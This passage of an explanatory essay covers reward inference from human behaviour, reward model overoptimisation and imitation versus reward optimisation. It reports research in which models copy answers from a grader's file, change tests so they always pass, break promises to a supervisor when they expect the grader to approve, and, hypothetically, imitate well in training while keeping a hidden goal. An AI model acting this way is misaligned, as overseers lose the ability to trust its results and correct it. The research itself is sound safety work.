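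Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. A sensible account has to state how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and may change their minds after hearing an argument. Someone who knew everything Nora would ever do would still have to make many such judgements.

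The conjecture is plausible, but the main argument doesn't need it, because even a tie prevents simplicity from selecting the true reward. The argument is more vulnerable at the constant c, which depends on the programming language. A language could be designed to express the sensible account in a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. This seems fair, since anyone who designed a language to favour the sensible account would already have to know it. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help. Simplifying only the reward doesn't help either, because the simplest reward is zero everywhere.

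This reverses the usual comparison between "what" and "how". The warehouse robot's ten-bit reward was enough because the robot already had a planner and a floor plan. When a person makes mistakes, the system has to learn the person's planner too. So even a complete description of Nora's behaviour isn't enough to work out what she wants.

### What cloning avoids

Behaviour cloning needs only π, so it never has to separate what a person wants from the mistakes they make. But it also copies the mistakes, so a clone of Nora would never go running. An IRL algorithm that treats all her behaviour as rational has much the same limit, because it finds something like the greedy account and reproduces her routine.

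Christiano made the same point with what he called the easy goal inference problem. Suppose a system has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He considers even this version wide open, although it removes every difficulty about data and computation.

The usual way to improve a machine learning system is to make its predictions more accurate, but Christiano writes that a perfectly accurate model of a person leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". To do better than the person, the system has to discard the right parts of the behaviour, and predictive accuracy doesn't test whether it has. Asking what the brain is optimising doesn't help much either, since the most principled answer may be reproductive success. Christiano accepts that simple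 models of error work well enough in narrow domains, such as driving, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

### Learning the biases from data

A neural network might be able to learn human biases even if nobody can write them all down. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with simulated human demonstrators on random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried positive or negative rewards. One kind of demonstrator planned only a few steps ahead. Two gave too much weight to immediate rewards, and one of these foresaw its own temptation and took a detour to avoid it. Another two overestimated or underestimated the chance that a move would go as intended. A sixth was unbiased, and each of the six also had a noisy version that sometimes chose worse actions at random.

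A network played the part of the planner. It received a map and a reward and predicted the demonstrator's moves. Because it was differentiable, the researchers could also run the training in the other direction, by holding the network fixed and adjusting the reward until the predicted moves matched the observed ones. They assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way on all similar maps, and they tried two ways round the impossibility result:

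- In one version, the system knew the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 maps. It learned the planner from these and then inferred the rewards for the other 1,000.
- In the other, it knew none of the rewards but assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal. The network first learned to imitate a perfect planner, and then the network and the rewards were free to change together.

To score an inferred reward, the researchers planned perfectly with it and measured how much of the maximum true reward this earned. These are the averages for the six demonstrators without noise and the six with noise:

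| Model of the demonstrator | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 87% | 47% |
| Assumed noisy but unbiased | 75% | 85% |
| Learned, with some rewards known | 87% | 92% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 87% | 86% |
| Learned, with neither assumption | 3% | 3% |
| Assumed optimal, with an exact planner instead of a network | 96% | 48% |

The large differences in the table come mainly from noise. Learning the planner was the safer choice when nobody knew whether the demonstrator was noisy. But without noise, it did no better than assuming perfect rationality, even though five of the six demonstrators were biased. An exact planner that ignored the biases did better than both, so the network's planning errors hurt performance more than the biases did. A system could do well despite the biases because the task mostly required identifying the best square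 on the map, and biased demonstrators often went there too.

The version with neither assumption supports Armstrong and Mindermann most directly. It predicted demonstrators' moves best when the walls changed, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. For the unbiased demonstrator, it predicted 72% of moves correctly, compared with 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner. Someone choosing between the methods by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked this one, because the network and the reward together described the behaviour well even though the reward didn't correspond to anything the demonstrator wanted.

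Shah later changed his mind about why the project mattered. He told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2020 that he had started from the idea that a superintelligent system would maximise some utility function, so the main task was to give it the right one. He no longer agreed with this, and was fairly confident that learning a reward from behaviour and then optimising it perfectly would not work. He preferred to aim for systems that try to help people while remaining unsure what they want. For example, a system asked to plan a city might read about earlier cities, survey future residents and check its plans with the person in charge. Inferring goals from watching people would be only a small part of that work.

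He had also come to view the noisily rational model, in which people take better actions more often, more favourably. A useful model of people has to give every action some probability and rank better actions higher, and this one does both. But it handles systematic errors badly. If Nora mistakenly stays in bed every morning, the model implies that she prefers it.

### Slightly wrong models of people

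Every model of human choice is somewhat wrong, so it matters how much a small error affects the inferred reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors the standard models tolerate with unlimited data. If a system assumes that people are optimal, any error can lead it to the wrong reward. If it uses the noisily rational model instead, it still infers a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the person takes the best actions most often in every situation. For that reward to rank all other policies correctly as well, the system can be wrong only about how random the person is.

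None of the standard models was robust to an error in the discount factor. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measured the size of the resulting errors and found that the inferred reward can have almost nothing in common with the person's, however close the assumed discount factor is to the true one. Skalse and Abate had earlier presumed that an almost correct discount factor would lead to an almost correct reward.

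The undetectable shaping term from the locked-door example, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), shows how this can happen. It leaves behaviour unchanged only for a person whose discount factor is exactly γ. Suppose γ is 0.98 and the potential Φ is 1,000 in one room and zero elsewhere. A system that plans with a discount factor of 0.99 then receives a net penalty of 10 for every visit to that room. If ordinary rewards are about 1, it will almost always avoid the room.

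A small error in the observed behaviour can also reverse the inferred preference. If a person values one option 0.02 more than another, the soft-optimal model with β = 1 predicts that they choose it 50.5% of the time. A recorded rate of 49.5% would imply that they prefer the other option by the same amount.

These are worst cases, and they look less alarming in ordinary life. Someone who chooses almost at random between two options loses little if a system picks the wrong one. It would also be odd for a person's preferences to include rewards of 1,000 that cancel almost perfectly. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that excluding such rewards in advance might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is not excluded too.

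Hong and Bhatia (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but they identify assumptions under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model of the person, so a more accurate model would lead to a more accurate reward. Skalse and Abate object that one of these assumptions is hard to interpret, and that Hong and Bhatia measure error by the numerical distance between rewards. A reward function with very small values is close to its negative by that measure, even though the two reward opposite behaviour.

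A robot can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who could not judge a cheaper product on its merits and bought one in flashy packaging. A robot that doesn't know this will conclude that the shopper values the packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst, under their true reward, of the options the robot thinks they had, and the robot learns the opposite of what they want. But some of these errors do much less harm than others, so a designer who is unsure which options the person had can lean towards the safer errors.

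A bias can even be informative if the system models it correctly. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person walks away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so their behaviour reveals nothing about the rewards, while an over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one. The paper also finds that treating a short-sighted person as noisily rational harms the inference more than the short-sightedness itself does.

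### Asking people, and letting them teach

People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable. They call these normative assumptions, because nobody can derive them from behaviour alone. One such assumption, that people are close to optimal, was enough to raise the score in Shah and colleagues' experiment from 3% to about 86%.

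Further assumptions could come from how a person reaches a decision. In the paper's example, Alice holds strong cards and calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want his money and think her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confident manner as a sign that his cards beat hers. She makes the same call in both cases, although the two rewards are exact opposites. But if Alice calculated the odds from the cards, she probably wants the money, and if she studied Bob's face, she probably wants to please him. Reading this from a human brain would require knowing which of its processes represent cards and which represent Bob.

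Asking people what they want is easier than inferring it from what they do. Nora could say that she wants to go running, and people can often recognise a good result that they could not have produced, so a system trained on their comparisons can avoid mistakes they make when acting. But an answer is also a piece of behaviour, and the order of the questions can change it. The Bradley–Terry formula behind most reward models assumes that people choose noisily but without bias. If tired raters favour whichever answer sounds more confident, the reward model will learn to score confidence as something people value, and a system trained on it will inherit the raters' mistake.

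*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) changes the human's situation rather than the model of the human. It defines a game, now often called an assistance game, in which a human and a robot share a reward that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward. Because both gain when the robot understands the reward, the human has a reason to teach it, unlike a person going about their own business.

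Suppose that a cook makes one dish, which can be soup or salad, and then a robot makes the next ten, which can be soup or vegetable pie. The robot thinks it equally likely that the cook is one of two types:

| Type of cook | Soup | Salad | Pie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable lover | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Soup lover | 5 | 0 | 0 |

If they cooked only for themselves, both types would make soup, and the robot would learn nothing about which type it was helping. It would then make soup too, because soup is worth 5 points per dish and pie averages 4. The vegetable lover would get a total of 55 points. If the vegetable lover makes salad instead, the robot can infer the type and make pies, which raises the total to 4 + 80 = 84. A robot that expects vegetable lovers to make salad can also infer from soup that the person is the other type.

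Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, because the robot still needs a model of how the human chooses. If someone who prefers vegetables makes soup out of habit, the robot interprets this as teaching and confidently serves soup ten more times. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes the requirement that the human be rational and exponentially reduces the computation needed to solve the game. In the larger problems this made solvable, the human taught, the robot interpreted the human's actions as teaching, and the human benefited. But the robot still has to know how the human departs from rationality.

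*AssistanceZero* (2025) applies large-scale game-solving methods to assistance games, in an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Singling out one goal takes about 1,330 bits, so a robot could not ask about every detail and would have to infer most of the goal from the person's actions. Such a goal is still narrow in Christiano's sense, because it describes what someone wants from an assistant in one task.

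Language models are another source of normative assumptions. Their training text includes many people describing what they want, regretting what they did and making excuses for each other. A model trained on this text can suggest that Nora probably wants to get up, although her alarm clock's records can't distinguish that account from the greedy one. It learned to do this by copying how people interpret one another, and it will also have copied their disagreements. In one study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and more text would not show which of them was right.

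## Copying people or optimising a learned reward: which fails more safely?

A system that treats people's errors as preferences learns the wrong reward. Reward models also go wrong for more ordinary reasons, such as too little data. Behaviour cloning makes errors too, so a comparison of the two methods has to consider the consequences of their errors as well as how common they are.

### One overrated answer in a hundred

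Suppose a language model writes 100 answers to a medical question, and their true quality ranges from 0 to 10. A reward model scores 99 of them correctly but gives 12 to the other, which confidently recommends a dangerous dose and deserves 0. A program that returns the highest-scoring answer will return the dangerous one, whereas a program that picks at random would return it 1% of the time.

If a developer instead trains a model to copy doctors, and one demonstration in 100 recommends the dangerous dose, the model will recommend it on about 1% of attempts. Cloning roughly preserves the error rate in this example, while searching for a high score turns a 1% error rate into a certain failure.

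A reward model does less harm by underrating a good answer than by overrating a bad one, because the search usually finds another good answer. Overrating becomes a bigger problem as the search gets longer. If the reward model badly overrates one answer in 10,000, a program that picks the highest-rated of 100 answers will choose an overrated one about 1% of the time. With 10,000 answers to choose from, it will do so 63% of the time.

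### How far a policy can follow a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then optimised a language model against them. At first both scores rose. After a while over-optimisation set in, and the gold score fell while the smaller reward model's score kept rising.

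They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. If the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.6 for n = 100. The gold score closely followed

d(α − βd) for picking the best of n answers, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α describes the initial improvement and β the damage from the reward model's errors. In the first formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance, d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

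Gao and colleagues mainly blame the fall in quality on answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better in the comparisons, so the policy learns to write answers far longer than any that people judged. Random noise in the scores doesn't explain the fall. If the noise is bell-shaped and varies as much as the true quality, half of any gain in score is real, so quality still rises.

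Over-optimisation can occur even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in the family of methods that includes DPO, and the formula that describes over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fitted these methods too. The risk comes from optimising a policy further than the preference comparisons can support.

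More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

A developer should therefore let K grow only in proportion to log M. If the number of comparisons rises from a thousand to a million, log M doubles, so the useful divergence doubles and the achievable improvement rises by about 41%. The theory behind the formula assumes that knowing the quality of one answer doesn't help predict the quality of another. Real reward models generalise between similar answers, but the formula still fitted them well in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and a gold model of 70 billion parameters.

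### Reward hacking in current models

Reward hacking is when a system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task. AI agents that can run programs and edit files have many ways to do this. In one test from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a large log. It found a file belonging to the grader and copied the answers from it.

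Thaman also compared two DeepSeek models built on the same pre-trained network. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training focused on SFT, exploited such shortcuts in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pre-training to RL, did so in 13.9%. The models' later training differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL. Claude Sonnet 4.5 exploited none of the standard tasks, so reward training doesn't always produce a high rate. Closing off the shortcuts reduced exploits by 88% without lowering the success rate.

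Agents can also game a reward they have not trained on. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that frontier models did this in simple test environments, where they earned high visible rewards but neglected hidden safety objectives. Further RL did not correct this.

A more worrying possibility is that training on rewards teaches a model to pursue the grader's approval in general. Such a model is hard to detect because it behaves as intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this tendency by changing what models believed about their graders. The models were intermediate versions of o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

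The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who want honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
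|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The late version was honest mainly when it believed that the grader wanted honesty. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a second test, on falsifying reports. They also taught the models conflicting preferences about harmless coding-style choices. Later versions increasingly followed the grader over users or company leaders, but their choices between users and leaders changed much less.

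The researchers checked whether later versions had simply absorbed the documents better, along with several other explanations, and found none that accounted for the results. The trend was weaker or uncertain on two of the four main coding tests. These versions had no safety training, so the figures don't describe a released product.

In most of these agent experiments, the reward came from a program that checked results rather than from a learned reward model. The experiments are still relevant because a learned reward also has exploitable flaws, and usually more of them.

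### The case for imitation

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitators of people would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they did. A system that did both would be a very poor imitation of a person, so better training makes this outcome less likely. If a system instead optimises a flawed reward, a disastrous action might score highest, and better training could make that action more likely.

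This argument is only about extinction. People also lie and commit fraud, and a good imitation of them would sometimes do the same.

Cohen and Hutter reply to six arguments that imitators could still be dangerous. Two come from Eliezer Yudkowsky and the others from Paul Christiano, David Krueger, Gwern Branwen, and Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Most of the arguments involve part of the imitator taking over its behaviour.

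| Origin | Argument | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Good prediction needs a part that decides what to think about. This part might seize resources in order to predict better. | Its choices have only ever affected the computation around it, so it has no reason to believe that they can affect the outside world. |
| Christiano, 2016 | The imitator might suspect that intelligent beings elsewhere are producing its data. It would then copy any "mistake" they planted to gain influence. | The same explanation without the beings is simpler, so the imitator should prefer it. |
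| Krueger, 2019 | "Achieve X" is simpler than "achieve X as a person would", so the imitator might learn to achieve X by any means. | People don't take over the world to achieve their goals, and a capable imitator would notice the difference. |
| Branwen, 2022 | An imitator of text might continue a story in which it is an AI that takes over the world. | It would write what a human author would write, and no author knows a plan that would work. |
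| Yudkowsky, 2023 | To imitate human planning, the imitator must contain a planner, which might decide to take control. | A planner inside a simulation produces a plan, but nothing carries the plan out. |
| Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | A part with its own goal might imitate well during training and pursue that goal afterwards. | Such a part is unlikely to arise, and training would wear it away. |

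The main argument is strongest when the imitator faces situations like those in its data. But demonstrations come from people who have limited power and can do only one thing at a time. No recording shows what someone would do if thousands of copies of them were running a country's companies and ministries. Cohen and Hutter's view that very few people would accept extinction is plausible, but it is a judgement about people in a position nobody has held. An imitator could match all its data and still behave differently from a person in that position.

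### Imitators that are weaker than people

Christiano raised a more practical problem in *Against mimicry*. A machine that can't do everything a person can may lack what he describes as the attraction of a copy, that it "never does anything you wouldn't do".

In his example, a person stacks blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks over the pile the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock over the pile just as the person does. By many natural measures, the robot therefore imitates the person best if it knocks over the pile every time.

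This follows from the behaviour-cloning loss. Of 100 demonstrations, 95 are quick successes and five are failures. The robot can't produce a quick success, so it can lower the loss only by making the five failures more likely, and it does this best by always failing. The person would want it to stack slowly, but that doesn't lower the loss because slow stacking never occurs in the data.

Something similar can happen with language. Suppose doctors often write "I have checked your records and this drug is safe for you". A clone without access to the records can write the same sentence without checking anything. Even though a doctor would have used the same words, the advice is dangerous because the clone lacks the information a doctor would use to judge whether the drug is safe.

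Christiano suggests maximising a quantity such as a reward inferred from the person's behaviour, or a rater's score for how well the robot reproduces what the person intended. Either could favour the slow success over the collapse. But maximising brings back the problem of overrated behaviour, so he would also like to find ways to fix direct imitation.

### The ceiling on imitation

A perfect copy performs only as well as the person it copies, but a clone that learns from many people can do better. Suppose every doctor has a 70% chance of making the right diagnosis in any case. A clone that gives the most common diagnosis would almost always be right, because the doctors' random mistakes would rarely outnumber their correct answers. If most doctors made the same mistake, though, the clone would repeat it.

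Developers can also improve the demonstrations. Christiano suggests that a person could work with the help of one AI system while another learns to imitate the pair. The new system could then help with the next set of demonstrations. This might take imitation far beyond what anyone can do alone, but it also weakens the safety argument for imitation. After several rounds the demonstrator is mostly a machine, so knowing that the system will only do what the demonstrator would do no longer rules out much.

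Optimising a reward can surpass the demonstrator more directly. AlphaGo Zero found moves that no human expert had shown it, because it learned which moves worked from the results of its games. But a reward learned from people's judgements is also limited by how well those people can judge. Optimising it can produce answers they could not have written, but if they can't tell a correct proof from a persuasive mistake, it will produce persuasive mistakes.

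The ceiling also affects how far we can generalise from the safety of today's models. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that their competence comes largely from imitation, and that this is why developers can easily get them to behave helpfully and honestly. If so, their behaviour is weak evidence about the safety of future systems that learn most of their abilities from rewards.

### Could a clone acquire a goal?

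The argument that rewards are simple can also be turned against cloning. If a goal and a planner are the shortest description of someone's behaviour, a network trained only to copy that behaviour might learn them, although nobody asked it to infer a reward. This is the concern in Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). With its assumptions spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

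1. Human behaviour comes largely from planning towards goals.
2. Over many situations, the goals and a planner take less space to describe than a list of reactions.
3. Training tends to find short descriptions.
4. A good clone will therefore contain something like a planner with goals.
5. The copy will not be exact, so it may plan for something that the person doesn't want.

Krueger's example is a person who plans only a limited time ahead. The network might learn to plan without learning the limit, and a system that plans over an unlimited future has more reason to gather power. But Krueger says he is very uncertain how much this matters. Small mistakes in the copy may be harmless, and developers might be able to choose networks that are unlikely to learn to plan.

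The second step is plausible only for varied behaviour. In the warehouse, a goal, floor plan and planner took up no less space than a table of moves when there was a single charging dock, but far less when the dock could be anywhere. A network therefore gains little by learning a planner if it copies one narrow skill, but may gain a lot if it copies people with many different goals.

However, the network in the second case would not need a goal of its own, and a fixed goal would be less useful to it because of the same variety that makes a planner useful. The network would have to work out the current goal each time, from the dock's position or from what a writer has said so far, and then predict how someone with that goal would act.

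The third step is as uncertain here as it was for rewards. Research on how training favours simple functions doesn't establish that training finds short programs, and a short planner may take too long for a network to run.

Data can also correct the kind of mistake in the fifth step. Suppose that leaving out a person's limits makes the description 50 bits shorter but lowers the predicted probability of a typical recorded action from 0.9 to 0.8. Encoding each action then takes 0.17 more bits, so about 300 actions cancel the 50-bit advantage. Cohen and Hutter similarly say that a capable imitator would distinguish human planning from unlimited planning. But data can't correct a mistake that doesn't affect predictions of the demonstrated actions. If each recording covers an hour of office work, a planner that looks a year ahead and one that looks a century ahead may predict almost the same actions.

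In Hubinger and colleagues' argument, even this correction fails. As Cohen and Hutter reconstruct it, part of the network has its own goal and understands that training will change it if it imitates badly. It therefore imitates well until training ends, so training on the demonstrations doesn't correct it.

Cohen and Hutter give two main objections. First, a part of the network that exists only because it helps to predict the next action doesn't need to model the world as continuing after the next training update. Second, if another part already computes what a person would do, the part with the goal only has to approve the result. A constant signal could do that equally well, so training should put those parameters to better use. They acknowledge that the second objection depends on the network's design and is not conclusive. They also point out that the original paper's examples are about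 RL, so the argument about imitators is an adaptation.

There is little direct evidence about whether clones acquire goals. A cloned language model's log-probabilities can serve as a reward, but this doesn't show that the network pursues a goal, because the log-probabilities of a policy that mostly repeats what it sees can also serve as a reward.

Højmark and colleagues' method gives a better test, because a system pursuing a goal should change its behaviour when it learns something new about how to achieve that goal. To check the method, they trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b using only SFT. The demonstrations for each version showed an assistant acting to please users, graders or company leaders. The researchers then taught each version new facts about what these groups preferred.

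On short programming tasks, all three versions followed the new preferences of the group they had learned to please. For example, the version trained to please graders used a certain coding style 81 percentage points more often when it believed that graders liked the style and users disliked it than when it believed the opposite. Both cases started from the same clone, so the demonstrations can't explain this difference. The clone had learned something more general than a list of actions, and it combined this with its new beliefs.

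This shows that cloning can produce goal-like behaviour, but the conditions favoured that result. The researchers kept only demonstrations that served the chosen group, and had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing this group seemed to be its own aim. The original model already leaned towards graders, and the version trained to please users still slightly preferred graders on three of the four tests. These results don't suggest that ordinary imitation produces a hidden goal that the demonstrators didn't have.

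Developers have repeatedly measured the dangers of optimising a flawed reward, while the case for worrying about a clone with its own goals still rests mostly on argument. Copying therefore seems to fail more safely when the demonstrators are competent and the system can do what they do. This advantage is smaller when the system is less capable than the demonstrators or has far more power than they had.

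### Cloning first, then optimising a reward

Many systems combine the two methods, as RLHF does when it starts from an SFT model. Cloning provides sensible initial behaviour, optimising the reward improves on it, and the KL penalty keeps the policy near the kinds of answers that the reward model can score accurately.

How much protection this gives depends on how the developer limits the change. Suppose a clone gives a disastrous answer once in a million attempts, and the reward model scores that answer above all others. If the system writes 100 answers and returns the highest-scoring one, it returns the disastrous answer at most once in 10,000 attempts, and its KL divergence from the clone is 3.6. RL with the same limit on divergence could produce a policy that gives the disastrous answer 31% of the time, because KL divergence is an average, and limiting it still allows a large change in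 the probability of a single answer.

The stricter protection also weakens over a long task. If an agent picks the best of 100 actions at each of ten steps, a particular sequence can become up to 100¹⁰ times more likely, so the protection rules out almost nothing.

Developers can also stop optimising early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and didn't give better quality at the same divergence, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Another option is to collect fresh comparisons of the policy's new answers and retrain the reward model during training. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that this will help with errors on unfamiliar answers but not with the ordinary noise in people's judgements.

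Staying close to a clone is also of limited use if the clone has already learned the wrong behaviour. Raising a behaviour's rate from one in a million to 96% requires a KL divergence of about 13, but raising it from 1% to 96% requires only about 4.3.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily cheating can get into the demonstrations. The task is to combine numbers to reach a target. The model writes its solution in one file and a program in another file tests it, but the model can edit both files. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the demonstrations, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. In about 1.2% of these, o4-mini had cheated, for instance by changing the test so that it always passed.

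After copying these demonstrations, the models almost never cheated. The researchers then trained them with RL to pass the test, and one Qwen model with seven billion parameters ended up cheating more than 96% of the time, nearly always by changing the test. The same model had not learned to cheat when it went through RL without the copying stage. A Llama model with eight billion parameters, however, hardly cheated at all.

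Neither stage alone would have caused the problem in the Qwen model. Cloning made the model slightly more likely to cheat, and RL reinforced the cheating when it occurred. The filter used the same flawed test as the reward, so it kept the demonstrations that had passed by cheating. Khalifa and colleagues could identify the cheating only because their puzzle also has an exact check that the model can't edit. Most real tasks have no such check, so developers would need to inspect the demonstrations in some other way before optimising.

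Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* tentatively proposes a fallback in case a flawed reward still produces bad motives. Developers would try to shape training so that reward hacking leads to a specific, fairly harmless interest in reward instead of something worse, such as a desire for long-term power. The late version of o3, which broke its promises when it believed the grader would approve, shows that they would have to choose that interest carefully.
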